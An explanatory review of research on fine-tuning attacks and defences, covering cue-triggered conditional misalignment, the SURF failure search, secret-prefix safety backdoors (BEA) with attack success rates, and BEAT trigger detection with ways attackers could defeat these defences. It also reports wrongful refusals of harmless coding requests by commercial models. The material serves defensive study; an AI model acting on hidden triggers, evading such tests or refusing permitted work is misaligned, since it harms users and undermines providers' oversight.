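*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a few hundred examples can create an unwanted cue. Developers train an assistant on many separate datasets, each with its own habits of wording and layout, and the model can learn to associate those habits with a behaviour. Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, learned to correct false claims about inventions from roughly 250 examples that used the same kind of question. It then rejected true claims about inventions when they were phrased as that kind of question.

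The team trained more models with different amounts of this data. The models rejected fewer true claims when the team removed the corrections or added examples of the model accepting true claims. In both cases, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The form of the question no longer predicted the answer, so the models had learned to respond to whether the claim was true.

A provider could apply this to safety data by putting refusals into the customer's format and adding harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, in the format of its refusals. The format would then not indicate whether to refuse, and the harmless examples might also limit over-refusal. However, Murray and colleagues were not studying attacks, and an attacker could still use a difference between the safety data and the customer's data that the provider hadn't noticed.

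### Testing with prompts that resemble the customer's

If a provider can't prevent a model from learning a cue, it can test for one before releasing the model. In their recipe experiment, Dubiński and colleagues wrote each question twice, once in ordinary wording and once with a feature of the training data, and compared the answers. A provider could do the same with harmful requests, using the topics, layout and wording of the customer's upload in the second version. More harmful answers to that version would suggest the model had learned a cue, even if it passed the ordinary test.

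The provider needs enough answers to find rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability r on each cued prompt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For the boredom question in the recipe experiment, where r was 8.7%, 33 answers give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The dinner-party question, at 1.4%, requires 213 answers, and the 0.41% average that remained after 10,000 chat examples would require about 730. A provider can run that many short tests, but it would have to repeat them for every plausible cue. A failure rate as low as 0.41% would also be of little use to most attackers.

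A test prompt doesn't always need to contain the exact cue. In the coding experiments, fill-in-the-blank code templates increased misalignment, and a note that the user was a professional programmer did so to a lesser extent. A provider that knew only that the customer's data was about programming could have found the misalignment.

Other cues are less predictable. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting on data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler. This method adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. When the instruction asked the model to play an unexpected character, the persona usually disappeared in ordinary tests. It returned almost every time under the same instruction, and often under one with the opposite meaning. With a different training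 instruction, only close paraphrases brought the persona back. A provider therefore can't know in advance how close its test prompts have to be.

Automated searches can try more possibilities. Murray and colleagues built one called SURF, which starts from a large list of features that a prompt might have, such as a subject, a tone or a required format. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five of these features, and a judge scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 100 for a chosen kind of failure. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight:

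w(a) = Σ s_j, summed over the kept prompts that contain feature a

Here s_j is the score of prompt j. If a feature appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 70, its weight is 160, and the next round picks it twice as often as a feature with a weight of 80. After several rounds, the search concentrates on features that reliably produce the failure.

SURF found surface cues that trigger refusals in commercial models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a harmless coding request that contained financial terms such as "invoice" and "voucher". In a search for wrongful refusals, all 75 final prompts caused them in Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

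A search could also look for an attacker's cue, which would switch refusals off instead of on. Dubiński and colleagues suggest SURF as one way to find conditional misalignment. A provider could improve its chances of finding a cue by taking SURF's list of features from the customer's upload, which an outside tester usually doesn't have. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent similarly adapted its harmful requests to patterns in the training data. Neither method was reliable enough to rule out a cue, and SURF can combine only features that are already described in words.

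### Tying refusals to a secret prefix

If a model refuses only in the safety data's format, the provider can also exploit this by putting every later request into that format.

Lyu and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's safety depended on its prompt format. They fine-tuned models without a safety prompt, which is an instruction to behave safely placed before the user's request, and added one only when serving the finished model. Llama 2 7B answered 18.08% of the direct harmful requests when it had the safety prompt during both training and testing, compared with 1.08% when it had the prompt only during testing. Leaving the prompt out of training also lowered its accuracy on mathematics slightly, from 33.5% to 30.0%. Training on mathematics had evidently weakened the model's safety mostly in the format used for that training. The team assumed that an honest company had done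 the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the method would stop a hostile customer.

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger version for use against hostile customers, the hidden-prompt defence that Huang and colleagues' survey calls BEA. The provider adds the hidden prompt, a secret prefix of random tokens, to the safety data and to every later request, but not to the customer's data, so the model learns to associate it with refusing harmful requests.

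The researchers tested the method against a customer dataset of 100 openly harmful examples, to which they added 11 refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on their list. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| Harmful examples only | 94.91 | 75.64 |
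| With plain refusals | 34.91 | 60.00 |
| With refusals behind a secret prefix | 3.64 | 14.91 |

Harmfulness scores from GPT-4 showed the same pattern, so the improvement didn't come only from stock phrases. General ability was about the same as with plain refusals. The method also helped when the harmful examples were hidden among 1,000 dialogue summaries. The rate for Llama 2 was then 72.00% without a defence, 22.55% with plain refusals and 10.55% with the prefix.

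Further tests support the explanation that the model had learned to associate the prefix with refusing. When the team left the prefix out of later requests, Llama 2's rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. Adding the prefix to requests for a model trained on plain refusals hardly helped, leaving the rate at 33.09%. The prefix therefore had to be present in both training and use. As the prefix, random text worked somewhat better than a meaningful safety instruction, which left the rate above 7%.

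The 3.64% result depended partly on how well the safety data covered the test. The 11 requests came from the same collection as the test requests, with one for each category of harm in the test. When a language model wrote the requests instead, the rate rose to 20.73%, which is still better than with plain refusals.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, later tested similar hidden triggers on four open models. All four refused harmful requests every time the trigger was present, and showed the triggered behaviour in no more than 2% of tests without it. For two of the models, 10 to 20 examples were enough to teach the association. The trigger often still worked after further training on general instructions, but training on code weakened it, and in some models the safety triggers were more fragile than others. The method was least durable when later training included strong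 or competing system instructions, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. A provider that installs the prefix before the customer's job, instead of during it, would therefore need to control the system instructions in the later training data.

Neither study tested attacks meant to defeat the prefix. Wang and colleagues recognised that a customer who guessed the prefix could train the model to ignore it, which is one reason they used random text. A random prefix is almost impossible to guess, but a user might get the fine-tuned model to repeat it. A provider could limit the damage by creating a new prefix for each job and not letting customers train the same model again.

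*Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a related defence, BEAT, whose success can depend on secrecy. BEAT detects hidden triggers by checking whether a user's input stops the model from refusing a harmful request chosen by the defender. When the attacker knew that request and trained the model to keep refusing it, BEAT's score for distinguishing triggered inputs from ordinary ones fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. BEAT scored 99.69% against a different adaptive attack. The paper argues that the first attack is unrealistic because a defender can keep the request secret and change it at random.

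The provider can't change a secret prefix so freely, because the model has learned one particular string. Secrecy also protects only against attacks that require knowing the prefix. A customer might instead train the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a cue the customer chose. No published test appears to have measured whether the model would comply or refuse when both the cue and the prefix are present.
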